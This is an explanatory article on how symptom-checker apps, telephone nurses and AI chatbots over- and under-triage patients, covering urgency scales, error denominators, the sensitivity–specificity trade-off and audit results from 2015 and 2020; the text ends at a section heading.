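# Under-triage and over-triage in symptom checkers and nurse telephone triage

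## What are under-triage and over-triage?

Triage is the sorting of people by how urgently they need care and where they should get it. Much of it now happens before a clinician has seen the patient, when someone at home uses a symptom checker (a website or app that asks about symptoms and advises on urgency, possible causes or both), calls a nurse line, or asks an AI chatbot. Under-triage is advice to seek less urgent care than the person needs, and over-triage is advice to seek more urgent care than they need.

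A hypothetical 58-year-old man wakes at two in the morning with a pressing tightness across his chest. He has no known heart disease, the tightness has lasted forty minutes, and pushing on his ribs doesn't change it. A symptom checker might advise him to call an ambulance. A nurse might arrange for a doctor to see him within the hour. A chatbot might say heartburn is a likely cause, suggest an antacid and an appointment in the morning, and tell him to call for help if the pain spreads to his arm.

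Which of these is a mistake depends on what is wrong with his chest, and nobody on the line knows that. Most people in his position are not having a heart attack. *Chest discomfort at night and risk of acute coronary syndrome* (2020) examined 1,655 recorded calls about chest discomfort to Dutch out-of-hours primary care services. It found that 12% of the callers had acute coronary syndrome, a sudden restriction of blood flow to the heart that includes heart attacks. The risk was 1.8 times as high for calls between midnight and nine in the morning as for calls at other hours. The chatbot has under-triaged the man if he has acute coronary syndrome, and the ambulance is over-triage if he has strained a muscle.

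### Urgency scales

To count such errors, researchers need a fixed scale. The simplest in common use has three triage levels: emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care. Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues (2022) used it to score 22 symptom checkers in *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*. Pairing the level a person needs with the level advised gives nine combinations, of which three are correct, three are under-triage and three are over-triage. The count ignores the size of the error, so telling someone with a heart attack to stay at home adds one to the under-triage total, and so does telling them to see their doctor.

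Services that deal with the public mostly use finer scales. *ABCD approach at the #7119 center, telephone triage system in Tokyo, Japan* describes how nurses sort callers into five colours: red for an ambulance at once, orange for care within about an hour, yellow within about six hours, green within a day, and blue for no need to attend. The Dutch system has six levels, from U0 (resuscitation) to U5 (self-care advice by telephone). Some American protocols have nine levels.

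Reducing these scales to three levels loses information, mostly in the middle. *Compliance with telephone triage advice among adults aged 45 years and older* lists the advice nurses can give on Australia's healthdirect helpline, which includes seeing a doctor immediately or within 4 hours, 24 hours, 72 hours or two weeks. A three-level scale may group all of these as "non-emergency care", so telling a caller who needed a doctor within four hours to see one within two weeks would not count as an error. Studies also set the emergency boundary in different places, so their "emergencies" can be different groups of people. Schmieding and colleagues counted "urgent care" as non-emergency when they compared studies, while Dutch researchers studying chest pain usually set the boundary to include everyone whom a clinician should see within an hour, whether in an ambulance or at a general practitioner's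 clinic.

### How the three kinds of adviser work

The classic symptom checker is a set of rules written by clinicians. *Self-triage for acute primary care via a smartphone application* (Verzantvoort, Teunis and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical example, the Dutch app "Should I see a doctor?" The user picks a body region and then a symptom, answers yes/no questions, sometimes with a pain scale, and checks a list of alarm symptoms. The app then advises the user to contact a doctor, gives self-care instructions, or reassures them that it is safe to wait. In every case it ends with safety-net advice, which explains what changes should make the person seek more urgent care. In England, the NHS, Britain's public health service, runs a checker called NHS 111 online, which uses the same algorithm as the 111 telephone service. It covers about 120 topics, handles one symptom at a time and gives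 no diagnosis.

Other checkers are statistical. They use estimates of how often each illness produces each symptom, and they choose the next question based on the answers so far. Naved and Luo (2024), in *Contrasting rule and machine learning based digital self triage systems*, report an average of 17.5 questions for rule-based systems and 29.2 for statistical ones. They also note that an engineer can find and change the exact rule behind a piece of bad advice, whereas the reason for a statistical system's output is often hard to trace.

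In both designs, users have to choose the menu option that matches what they feel, and nobody checks their choice. In the Dutch app study, nurses telephoned 126 users and triaged them again. The app had given 14 of them less urgent advice than the nurse did. The researchers knew which complaint the user had entered in ten of those 14 cases, and in six of the ten the nurse had started from a different complaint. For example, one user had entered a throat complaint, while the nurse had worked from a cough.

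In telephone triage, a nurse applies a protocol, a fixed set of questions and rules, on paper or in software, that leads from symptoms to a triage level. Naved and Luo say that 95% of nurse call centres in the United States use the Schmitt-Thompson protocols. According to Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content's *Office-Hours Telehealth Triage Protocols User's Guide* (2026), the nurse finds the main symptom, opens the matching protocol (there are 268 for adults), and works through questions ordered from the most serious possibilities to the least. She must know the answer to every question at one level before moving down to the next, and she stops at the first "yes", which fixes the triage level. In the adult protocol for neurological problems, for example, sudden numbness on one side of the body that is still present means calling 911, while weakness on one side that came on gradually over days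 means a visit to the doctor's office now.

The guide also lets the nurse upgrade the result for a patient whose history worries her, which it calls medically safe, but it discourages downgrading and warns of legal consequences. If two protocols give different answers, the caller gets the more urgent one. A patient who sounds very sick or weak should come in immediately, even if every answer was "no". These rules all deliberately lean towards over-triage.

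England's 111 telephone service works on the same principle, with call handlers who are not clinicians. NHS Pathways' *How it works* lists the opening questions, which cover consciousness, breathing, choking, fits, and conditions that callers tend to recognise themselves, such as a heart attack or stroke. A serious enough answer triggers an ambulance and ends the questioning. Otherwise the handler moves on to a body map and the caller's worst symptom, and passes the call to a nurse or other clinician if it becomes too complex. According to *An analysis of NHS 111 demand for primary care services*, the questions continue until the handler reaches a condition that the caller's answers cannot safely rule out. The caller is therefore given the most urgent level that the handler could not rule out, rather than the level that best fits the most likely explanation.

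If the man with the tight chest called in the Netherlands, the triage assistant would first check for signs of collapse, then ask about the type of pain, how long it has lasted, how bad it is, how it has changed, where it is, whether it spreads, and whether he is sweating, sick or faint. The software turns the answers into an urgency code, which the assistant can overrule after speaking to the supervising doctor.

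A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has no such list unless a developer supplies one. It generates its answer piece by piece from patterns learned in training on very large amounts of text. The man can describe his night in his own words, mention his father's heart attack in passing, and ask what a term means, which removes the menu problem. Naved and Luo see this ability to handle free language as the main advantage over earlier automated systems, which could not clarify what a patient meant. They weigh it against the false statements an LLM makes up, answers that vary from one occasion to the next, and reasoning that is hard to inspect. The chatbot also may not ask about breathlessness or sweating before it offers an opinion. Its answer may contain several levels at once, as the invented reply about heartburn did, and whoever scores it must then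 decide which level to count.

### The reference standard

Under-triage and over-triage are judged against a reference standard, the triage level that researchers take as correct. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, reviewed 19 studies and found that most used a panel of two or more doctors to set this standard. The doctors usually rated each case separately and then settled their disagreements by discussion. In a few studies, a single triage nurse set the standard. Naved and Luo say that triage has no gold standard, because competent clinicians would send the same patient to different places.

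The alternative is to judge the advice by the patient's final diagnosis, which changes the meaning of over-triage. If the man's tightness proves to be a strained muscle, the ambulance will count as over-triage, even though most doctors hearing his story at two in the morning might have sent one. A panel working only from what he said on the telephone might judge the same ambulance correct. For advice of the same quality, over-triage rates should therefore look higher against diagnoses than against panels. Under-triage rates can also look higher against diagnoses, because a panel will not fault an adviser for missing a heart attack that nobody could have suspected.

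### The confusion matrix, and one rate with two values

Once every case has a correct triage level, researchers build a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often each level was advised for each correct level. With three levels, the table has nine cells. Several common measures need a two-way split, so researchers often merge levels and look at one split at a time, such as emergency or not, or doctor or no doctor.

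In an invented example, a service takes 1,000 calls, 50 of them from people with emergencies. The service misses 10 of these emergencies and sends 120 other callers to emergency care needlessly.

| | Emergency | Not an emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to emergency care | 40 | 120 | 160 |
| Not sent to emergency care | 10 | 830 | 840 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Three quantities describe the table:

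- Prevalence is the share of callers who really have an emergency: 50 ÷ 1,000 = 5%.
- Sensitivity is the share of true emergencies that the service sends to emergency care: 40 ÷ 50 = 80%.
- Specificity is the share of non-emergencies that the service does not send to emergency care: 830 ÷ 950 = 87.4%.

This service's under-triage rate depends on the denominator. The 10 missed callers are 1% of all calls and 20% of all emergencies, and a report could accurately call either figure the "under-triage rate". It could also divide by the number of callers who were not sent to emergency care. The over-triage rate can likewise be calculated in three ways.

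| The errors as a share of | Under-triage (10 callers) | Over-triage (120 callers) |
|---|---|---|
| All callers | 10 of 1,000 = 1.0% | 120 of 1,000 = 12.0% |
| Callers with the same true need | 10 of 50 = 20.0% | 120 of 950 = 12.6% |
| Callers who got the same advice | 10 of 840 = 1.2% | 120 of 160 = 75.0% |

Hospitals use the same two words when they decide whether to call out a full trauma team for an injured patient, and trauma researchers have published conflicting definitions. *Calculating trauma triage precision* defines the over-triage rate as the share of patients seen by the trauma team who did not need it, which would be 75% in the invented service. *The advanced machine learner XGBoost did not reduce prehospital trauma mistriage* defines it as the share of patients with minor injuries whom the model classed as major, which would be 12.6% there.

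Two Swedish studies reported under-triage both as a share of patients for whom the hospital did not call the full trauma team and as a share of severely injured patients. In *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation of the new national trauma team*, 50 severely injured patients did not get the full team under the older criteria. They were 4.8% of the 1,037 patients without the team and 53.8% of the 93 severely injured patients. In *Trauma triage criteria as predictors of severe injury*, there were 47 such patients, who were 11.2% of those without the team and 28.8% of the severely injured. Which study has the higher under-triage rate therefore depends on the denominator. The patient groups differed, so these rates don't show which hospital triaged better.

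Studies of apps and telephone lines often divide by all users or callers. The 14 people whom the Dutch app under-triaged were 11% of the 126 whom the nurses telephoned, and the researchers called that the under-triage figure. They were 16% of the 87 who needed a doctor according to the nurse. The gap is small here because 69% of the group needed a doctor. It widens as the condition gets rarer, which follows from a simple relation:

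Missed emergencies as a share of all callers = prevalence × (1 − sensitivity)

In the invented service, missed emergencies make up 5% × 20% = 1% of all calls. If the service keeps its 80% sensitivity but takes so many more calls about colds that emergencies fall to 1% of calls, missed emergencies drop to 0.2% of all calls, even though someone with a heart attack is as likely as before to get the wrong advice. Rates calculated over all callers therefore depend on the mix of calls as well as the quality of the advice, and are only comparable between services with similar callers. Sensitivity does not directly depend on the share of calls that are emergencies, but it can still differ between services if one's emergencies are more obvious than another's.

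Many publications report triage errors without saying whether they were over-triage or under-triage. Nguyen, Meczner and colleagues (2022) describe such studies in *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care*.

### Why lowering one error usually raises the other

In the 2015 data that Schmieding and colleagues reanalysed, the symptom checker iTriage advised emergency care for every case. Such a tool never misses an emergency, so its sensitivity is 100%, but its specificity is zero. An app that always advised self-care would have zero sensitivity and 100% specificity. Neither tool distinguishes emergencies from other cases, and every useful adviser falls somewhere between these two extremes.

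The balance between under-triage and over-triage depends partly on a cut-off. Any adviser can be thought of as ranking callers by how worrying they sound and sending everyone above a certain point to emergency care. No cut-off separates heart attacks from strained muscles perfectly, because over the telephone some heart attacks sound no worse than strained muscles. Lowering the cut-off catches some of the emergencies that sounded mild, but it also sends more harmless cases to emergency care. Raising it does the reverse.

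Manten, Melessen and colleagues (2026), in *Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score for telephone triage*, tested a points score called INTERCHEST on 280 people who had called a Dutch out-of-hours service with chest pain. A caller gets one point each for known coronary heart disease, age (65 or over for women, 55 or over for men), pain that comes with effort, a feeling of pressure, and a marked sense of alarm in the triage assistant. The caller loses a point if pressing on the chest reproduces the pain. Within six weeks, 36 of the 280 (12.9%) had a major event, meaning death or an urgent condition that needed hospital treatment. The researchers then changed only the cut-off. The percentages below come from the paper, and the head counts are calculated from them.

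| Urgent if the score is at least | Sensitivity | Specificity | Events missed (of 36) | Others flagged as urgent (of 244) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 5% | 2 | 232 |
| 1 | 86% | 27% | 5 | 179 |
| 2 | 67% | 57% | 12 | 106 |

Raising the cut-off from 0 to 1 spares 53 people an urgent response and misses three more events, or about 18 people spared for each extra miss. The next step spares another 73 people and misses seven more events, or about ten people for each. The best cut-off depends on how much worse a missed heart attack is than a needless night-time visit. The invented caller would score at least 2, one point for his age and one for the feeling of pressure, so he is urgent at every cut-off in the table. A woman of 58 with the same story would get no point for age, so at a cut-off of 2 she would be urgent only if she alarmed the triage assistant. The exact figures are uncertain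 because there were only 36 events, and because assistants had completed the extra questions for only 22% of eligible callers, a group at higher risk than the rest. The 67% could plausibly be anything from 49% to 81%.

Computer models that output a probability work the same way. *Evaluating performance and potential clinical benefit*, which tests a model that predicts severe injury, explains that each probability threshold gives one point on a curve of sensitivity against false alarms. The researchers used two settings, one chosen to miss 5% of severe injuries and the other to wrongly flag 35% of patients without severe injuries.

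People also have cut-offs, though nobody sets them directly. Vicovaro, Mignemi and colleagues (2025), in *A new Bayesian method for the estimation of emergency nurses' thresholds*, estimate the lowest severity at which each telephone nurse will send an emergency vehicle. Two nurses could rank callers identically by severity and still make different errors, because one sends a vehicle at a lower severity than the other.

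The trade-off between sensitivity and specificity also appears when nurses overrule software. In *Accuracy of telephone triage in primary care patients with chest discomfort*, which covered 2,023 Dutch calls, nurses changed the computer's urgency code in 13% of calls, mostly upwards. This raised sensitivity for life-threatening diagnoses from 0.73 to 0.86 and lowered specificity from 0.43 to 0.34. Sensitivity rose slightly more than specificity fell, so the nurses may have heard something in the calls that the software's questions did not capture, but mostly they had lowered the cut-off for urgency.

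An adviser can reduce both errors at once only by distinguishing urgent from non-urgent cases more accurately, which takes better information or better use of existing information. A doctor with an electrocardiogram has far more information than anyone assessing a patient by telephone. Smaller additions can also help, such as the time of the call, which is easy to record. In the Dutch figures, a man who calls about chest symptoms between midnight and 9 a.m. is more than twice as likely to have acute coronary syndrome as a man who calls at another time. A protocol with a lower cut-off at night and a slightly higher one by day could in principle catch more heart attacks without sending more ambulances.

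## How often do symptom checkers get the urgency wrong, and in which direction?

Few publications explain in detail how symptom checkers choose between urgency levels, so researchers mostly study their errors through audits. In an audit, researchers set the correct triage level for each of several vignettes (short written descriptions of patients), enter them into the checker and count how often its advice matches.

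### The 2015 audit

Most later studies have copied the audit by Semigran, Linder and colleagues (2015), *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage*. It used 45 vignettes from textbooks and other medical sources. Fifteen described emergencies, such as a blood clot in the lungs, fifteen described problems that called for a non-emergency visit, such as a middle-ear infection, and fifteen described problems that people could reasonably treat at home, such as a viral cold. According to *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* (2026), which proposes a reporting standard for such studies, two doctors set the correct triage levels and an unrelated researcher typed the cases in.

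The audit covered 23 free checkers in English, of which 15 gave triage advice. Most of the 15 failed to process at least one case, so they produced 532 answers instead of 675. The advice was right in 57% of the answers. It was right for 80% of emergencies, 55% of non-emergencies and 33% of self-care cases. The accuracy of individual checkers ranged from 33% to 78%. A tool that gave the same answer every time would also score 33%, because each level has 15 of the 45 cases.

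Schmieding, Mörgeli and colleagues (2021) reused these data in *Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons* and counted the errors by direction. The checkers over-triaged in 182 of the 532 answers (34%) and under-triaged in 49 (9%), so the typical mistake in 2015 was to send someone with a minor problem to a doctor or an emergency department.

### The same vignettes five years later

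For their 2022 paper, Schmieding and colleagues ran the same 45 vignettes, with the same correct answers, through 22 symptom checkers that were available in 2020 and gave triage advice. They included only apps with at least 100,000 downloads and a user rating of at least four stars. Two doctors on the team first added details that a modern checker was likely to ask for, such as when the main symptom began. A research assistant with no clinical training then entered the cases.

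The median checker gave the right advice in 56% of cases, compared with 59% in 2015. The mix of errors changed far more, as the paper's two confusion matrices show. Each column covers the cases that needed one level of care, and the percentages are shares of that column.

Advice from 11 checkers, 2015:

| Advice given | Needed emergency care (130 answers) | Needed non-emergency care (128) | Needed self-care (127) |
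|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 103 (79%) | 41 (32%) | 23 (18%) |
| Non-emergency care | 22 (17%) | 74 (58%) | 46 (36%) |
| Self-care | 5 (4%) | 13 (10%) | 58 (46%) |

Advice from 17 checkers, 2020:

| Advice given | Needed emergency care (202 answers) | Needed non-emergency care (205) | Needed self-care (193) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 116 (57%) | 26 (13%) | 6 (3%) |
| Non-emergency care | 80 (40%) | 147 (72%) | 99 (51%) |
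| Self-care | 6 (3%) | 32 (16%) | 88 (46%) |

Over-triage outnumbered under-triage by 2.82 to 1 in 2015 and by 1.11 to 1 in 2020. (The paper bases the 2015 ratio on 110 over-triage and 39 under-triage errors. The cells of its table add up to 40 under-triage errors, which makes 2.75 to 1.)

These tables cover fewer checkers than the audits tested. Four of the 15 checkers in 2015 (iTriage, Isabel, Symcat and Symptomate) and five of the 22 in 2020 never advised self-care. Such a checker over-triages every self-care case, so Schmieding and colleagues left these tools out to see how the others behaved. The omission changes the self-care column most. In 2015, all 15 checkers together got 58 of 174 self-care answers right, which is the 33% in the original audit. The four omitted checkers gave 47 of those answers, all wrong, so without them the figure rises to 58 of 127, or 46%. The emergency figure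 falls only from 80% to 79%.

Overall accuracy in the tables was almost the same in 2015 and 2020, at 61% and 59%. But the checkers missed 21% of emergencies in 2015 and 43% in 2020, nearly always by advising an ordinary appointment rather than self-care. The share of non-emergencies they sent to emergency care fell from 25% to 8%. A higher threshold for advising emergency care would produce this pattern. When all the tested tools are included, the median sensitivity of individual checkers for emergencies also fell, from 86% to 52%, and their median specificity rose from 82% to 93%.

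In both years, the checkers gave advice that was too urgent in 54% of self-care cases. By 2020 that advice was less excessive, directing most of these people to a doctor's office and few to an emergency department.

The two ratios also depend on the mix of cases in the test set. On a three-level scale, nobody can over-triage an emergency or under-triage a self-care case, and a third of these vignettes were emergencies, far more than any real service sees. Suppose 1,000 users include 50 with emergencies, 550 who need a non-emergency visit and 400 who need only self-care, and the checkers err at the rates in the tables. Over-triage would outnumber under-triage by 5.9 to 1 with the 2015 checkers and by 2.7 to 1 with the 2020 checkers. The 2015 checkers would miss 10 of the 50 emergencies and send about 249 people to emergency care unnecessarily. The 2020 checkers would miss 21 and unnecessarily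 send about 82, which is roughly 15 fewer needless emergency referrals for each additional missed emergency. Neither audit assessed whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

The trend needs careful reading because the two tables mostly compare different products. Only eight of the 15 checkers from 2015 were still available in 2020, and five of those eight improved their overall accuracy. Where a checker listed several possible diagnoses with different urgency levels, the 2015 team scored the most urgent one and the 2020 team scored the one listed first, which would make the 2020 checkers look less cautious. This difference can explain very little of the trend, though. It affected three checkers (K Health, HealthTap and WebMD), and two of them are missing from the 2020 table because they never advised self-care. The vignettes had also been public for years, so developers could have tuned their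 products on them, which would probably have made the 2020 checkers do better than they would on new cases.

### The Australian audit

An audit by a different team supports the shift. In *The quality of diagnosis and triage advice*, Hill, Sim and Mills (2020) tested free checkers available in Australia on 48 vignettes, some from the 2015 set and some new. Nineteen checkers gave triage advice, and it was right in 338 of 688 tests (49%). It was right 63% of the time for emergencies, 56% for urgent cases, 30% for non-urgent cases and 40% for self-care.

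The 49% is not directly comparable with the 57% from 2015, because the Australian team used four urgency levels, and more levels mean more ways to be wrong. Schmieding and colleagues therefore compared all the data sets only on whether the person needs emergency care. On that measure, the median checker in the Australian data had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 95.5%, much closer to the Schmieding group's 2020 results than to those from 2015.

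Hill and colleagues described the symptom checkers' advice as generally risk-averse, and on their four-level scale it was. In 40% of tests with non-urgent and self-care cases, the checkers advised urgent or emergency care. In 10% of tests with emergencies, they advised a non-urgent visit or self-care. One checker, Family Doctor, advised self-care for acute liver failure and a non-urgent visit for a stroke. The label "risk-averse" does not show that a group of checkers can be over-cautious about minor problems and still miss a good share of emergencies.

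### The right diagnosis with the wrong urgency

Symptom checkers often give the wrong urgency advice even when they identify the illness correctly. Schmieding and colleagues looked at answers in which a checker had listed the correct diagnosis first. The triage level was still wrong for 57 of 151 answers (38%) in the 2015 data, 88 of 234 (38%) in the 2020 data and 58 of 125 (46%) in the Australian data.

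When symptom checkers identified the illness correctly but got the urgency wrong, 52 of the 57 errors in the 2015 data were over-triage, compared with 46 of 88 in 2020. The shift away from caution therefore appears in these cases too, which suggests that the two groups of checkers attached different levels of urgency to the same diagnosis. Differences in diagnostic accuracy explained little of the variation in triage accuracy between individual checkers, about 2% in the 2015 data and no more than 18% in any of the three data sets.

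One explanation is that developers assign the wrong urgency level to a diagnosis in their database. Another is that the right level differs by country, since a problem that needs a same-day doctor's appointment in one health system may be handled by a pharmacist in another. Schmieding and colleagues doubt that national differences explain all the errors, because countries mostly agree on what an emergency is, and 24 of the 88 errors in 2020 were about whether a case was an emergency. A third possibility is that one diagnosis can cover cases of different urgency. Asthma can mean a mild wheeze or a life-threatening attack, so a checker that stores one level per diagnosis will get one of them wrong.

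### How warning questions add up

Many symptom checkers, like the nurses' protocols, give urgent advice after a single "yes" to a warning question, which also causes false alarms. Each question may cause few false alarms on its own, but they add up over many questions.

Let *f* be the chance that a harmless case gets a "yes" on any one question, and *n* the number of questions. The chance that a harmless case passes one question without an alarm is 1 − *f*. If the questions err independently, the chance of passing all of them is (1 − *f*)^*n*, and so:

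Share of harmless cases that trigger an alarm = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If each of ten questions has an independent 3% chance of being wrongly positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.97^10, or 26%. The 3% is assumed for illustration, and the result is sensitive to it.

| Wrongly positive, per question | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions | 40 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
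| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 3% | 14% | 26% | 46% | 70% |

Real checkers can ask many questions. *Evaluating the diagnostic and triage performance of digital and online symptom checkers* (2024) tested eight of them on heart attack cases and reports that one asked about 43 questions per case. Only some of a checker's questions can trigger an alarm, so the right-hand column is an upper range for such a tool and probably not a realistic estimate.

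The 26% figure also assumes that the ten questions go wrong independently, which is a simplification. Someone who describes every pain as severe will tend to set off several questions at once, and this overlap lowers the total. It could range from 3%, if the questions always went wrong for the same people, to 30%, if no two ever went wrong for the same person, so 26% is close to the upper limit.

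Developers accept these false alarms because each added question also helps catch emergencies. Suppose each question picks up 20% of emergencies, again independently. Five questions would then catch 67% of emergencies and raise a false alarm in 14% of harmless cases, while ten would catch 89% and raise a false alarm in 26%. Halving the list would therefore reduce false alarms but miss about three times as many emergencies. In this example, it works better to keep all ten questions and require two positive answers. The tool then catches 62% of emergencies, slightly fewer than the five-question list, with false alarms in only about 3% of harmless cases. Real emergencies don't fit these assumptions so neatly, and some symptoms, such as a face that droops on one side, should trigger urgent advice on their own. But the example shows why a tool that weighs answers together can do better than one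 that stops at the first "yes".

The audits recorded each checker's final advice but not what happened at each question, so they can't show how much of the over-triage in 2015 came from stacked questions and how much from urgency levels that developers had set too high.

### One study, reported as 90.1% and as 25.9%

In *How accurate are digital symptom assessment apps for suggesting conditions*, Gilbert, Mehl and colleagues (2020) tested eight apps and seven British general practitioners (GPs) on 200 vignettes. Ada Health, which makes one of the apps, funded the study, and all but one of the researchers had worked or consulted for the company or held shares in it. Eight other doctors typed the cases into the apps, while the GPs assessed them in mock telephone consultations with a doctor who played the patient. A separate panel of three doctors set the correct urgency level for each case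 on a six-step scale: ambulance, emergency department, primary care within four hours, primary care the same day, non-urgent primary care, and care at home. WebMD gave no overall urgency advice, so the urgency results cover the other seven apps.

Two later systematic reviews give different figures for this study's average triage accuracy. *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* (Wallace, Chan and colleagues, 2022) lists it as 90.1%, the top of its range, while Kopka and colleagues list 25.9%, the bottom of theirs.

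The 90.1% is what Gilbert and colleagues call "safe" advice, meaning advice that matched the panel's level, was more urgent, or was at most one level less urgent. All over-triage therefore counts as safe. An app that told all 200 patients to go to an emergency department would score 100%, because that advice is only one level less urgent than calling an ambulance. Some under-triage also counts as safe, such as advice to stay at home for someone who should have seen a doctor at some point. The measure excludes cases for which an app gave no urgency advice. Some apps gave none for a large part of the set because the patient was too young or pregnant, or because the app did not recognise the complaint.

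The 25.9% most likely comes from a chart in the same study showing how often each app exactly matched the panel's urgency level, as a share of all the vignettes, so cases without an answer count against the app. The lowest figure that Kopka and colleagues take from the study, 11.5%, is exactly 23 of 200. That figure is for Symptomate, which also had the highest "safe" score of the seven apps, at 97.8%.

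When the apps gave advice, about 10% of it was at least two levels less urgent than it should have been, compared with 3% for the GPs. The apps ranged from 2% for Symptomate to 20% for Buoy. These figures are the share of advice not scored as safe. The safety scores don't measure accuracy as the 2015 audit did, and they can't be used to calculate over-triage.

*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Based Chatbots in Analyzing Orthopedic Pathologies* (2025) misreports another figure from the study, citing it for an accuracy of 99% for Ada's app. In the study, Ada suggested at least one condition in 99.0% of vignettes, and the correct diagnosis was among its first three suggestions in 70.5%.

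### What the systematic reviews can add

Systematic reviews mostly document the disagreement among studies on this question without settling it. Chambers, Cantrell and colleagues (2019), in *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*, included 27 studies and rated the evidence on patient safety as weak. They found that algorithms tended to be more cautious than health professionals, which fits the 2015 audit, one of the studies they included.

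Wallace and colleagues found six studies of triage accuracy, with averages ranging from 49% to 90% (the Gilbert figure). Symptom checkers usually do best on emergencies, but the review includes an exception, a study of 42 eye-related vignettes in which WebMD gave appropriate advice for 39% of the emergencies and 88% of the non-urgent cases. A checker's tendency to under-triage can vary from one part of medicine to another, and a general audit with two or three cases per body system won't detect that.

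The review by Kopka and colleagues is the most recent of the three, and 14 of its 19 studies tested symptom checkers. They judged that 17 of the 19 had a high or unclear risk of bias in at least one respect, most often because the cases were textbook ones. Average accuracy per study ranged from 25.9% to 88.0%. Scores for the same checker also varied widely between studies, from 11.5% to 77.8% for Symptomate and from 52.2% to 80.0% for NHS 111 online. *Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation*, a 2021 audit by Ceney, Tolond and colleagues, reported the highest single result, 90.0% for Doctorlink, which no other study had tested. Because method alone can change results this much, ranking checkers across different studies means little. Comparisons within one study, on one set of cases, are more reliable.

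### Checkers compared with laypeople

A symptom checker is useful only if it judges urgency better than people do without one. In the 2021 benchmark, Schmieding and colleagues gave the 45 vignettes to 91 American adults without medical training, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They replaced medical terms with plain words ("runny nose" for "rhinorrhea") and offered a bonus to anyone who matched or beat the average checker of 2015. The participants got 61% right on average, against 58% for the 15 checkers. Most participants did better than 10 of the 15 checkers.

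The later audit used the same cases, so we can compare all three groups side by side. The checker columns come from the two matrices above.

| Share judged correctly | 11 checkers, 2015 | 17 checkers, 2020 | 91 laypeople, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 79% | 57% | 68% |
| Non-emergencies | 58% | 72% | 68% |
| Self-care cases | 46% | 46% | 47% |

The symptom checkers of 2015 recognised emergencies better than laypeople did, but they also raised more false alarms. They sent 18% of self-care cases to emergency care, compared with 4% for laypeople. The checkers of 2020 raised fewer false alarms, but they recognised fewer emergencies than laypeople did and were no better at identifying cases that needed no care. Laypeople also leaned towards caution, making about 1.5 over-triage errors for every under-triage error, a ratio between those of the 2015 and 2020 checkers.

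Some symptom checkers are better than the averages suggest. Schmieding and colleagues compared each of the 22 checkers from 2020 with the median layperson on two decisions. Four (Mayo, Ada, Isabel and Healthwise) had higher accuracy, sensitivity and specificity in deciding whether a case was an emergency. Another five (Healthy Children, NHS, Drugs.com, Healthily and Earlydoc) did better on all three measures in deciding whether the person needed professional care at all. No checker beat the median layperson on all three measures for both decisions, so a person would need to know which question they were asking before choosing an app.

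In the 2021 benchmark, symptom checkers and laypeople mostly got different vignettes wrong within each urgency level. Because they had similar scores but made different mistakes, they could in principle correct each other, though only if people can tell when the checker is wrong.

The review by Kopka and colleagues, which pooled more studies, found a slightly better result for the checkers. On average, checkers judged 74.5% of emergencies correctly and laypeople 67.9%. For self-care cases, the averages were 42.1% and 35.6%, and for non-emergencies both groups scored about 70%. These averages come from different studies with different cases, and only four of the studies tested laypeople, so the choice of vignettes could easily explain gaps of six or seven points. Checkers' accuracy on self-care cases ranged from 0% to 74%, a far wider spread than the gap between the two groups.

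Kopka and colleagues conclude that laypeople may not need help recognising emergencies and could gain more from help deciding whether they need care at all. The second point is reasonable, since laypeople and symptom checkers both do worst at that decision. The first is harder to accept because, by the study's own figures, laypeople miss about a third of emergencies. A tool that reliably caught even some of those would be useful, but in 2020 the average symptom checker missed more emergencies than laypeople did.

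### Checkers since 2020

Few audits cover current checkers. One of the newest studies that Kopka and colleagues reviewed is their own test of 12 checkers on 45 real cases from a website where people ask doctors for advice. Most studies published in 2025 and 2026 tested one tool at a time, often on a specific group of patients.

*Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* (2025) describes a test of Platform24's rule-based checker on real Swedish cases that health services had reported to the authorities because of incorrect triage. The researchers work for Platform24. The checker's advice was correct in 91% of the cases and safe in 94%, which is a good result for cases that had already been triaged incorrectly. But a case usually reaches the authorities because a patient got too little care, so a cautious checker would do well on these cases, and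 the study gives little information about how many people with minor problems the same checker would send to hospital.

In Turkey, *Agreement and Classification Performance of a Mobile Self-Triage Application* (Önler, Serin and Caglar, 2026) compared a locally developed tablet app with professional triage in 2,274 stable adults who had walked into an emergency department. This is a much larger test with real patients, but all of them had already decided to go to hospital, and the app covered only a fixed list of complaints. Its error rates therefore apply to sorting patients in a waiting room, not to advising people at home. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (2026), a systematic review, cites one study in which Ada's consumer app over-triaged 57.1% of cases, whereas errors in the 2020 audit were evenly balanced.

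*Patient Navigation Behavior in a Symptom-Based Self-Triage Mobile App* (2025) still describes symptom checkers as generally risk-averse tools that favour sensitivity over specificity. That description fit the 2015 audit, but the median checker in 2020 missed nearly half of the emergencies. Health services that rely on the description today may be assuming a margin of safety that the median checker did not have in 2020. *Symptom checkers* (2026) notes that several health systems officially encourage people to use these tools. Repeating the 2015 audit on unpublished cases would be a cheap way to find out where their cut-offs are now.

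## How often do telephone nurses and call handlers get the urgency wrong?

Studies of telephone triage have reported under-triage rates from 0.04% to 41% of calls. Much of that spread comes from how researchers identified errors. Some asked doctors to listen to recordings, some had actors call with a scripted illness, and others checked whether the caller went to hospital soon afterwards. The figures therefore don't settle whether nurses make fewer mistakes than symptom checkers. One would expect them to, because a nurse can rephrase a question, hear that a caller is short of breath, or ask to speak to the patient, and a symptom checker's menu allows none of this.

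### Doctors listening to recordings

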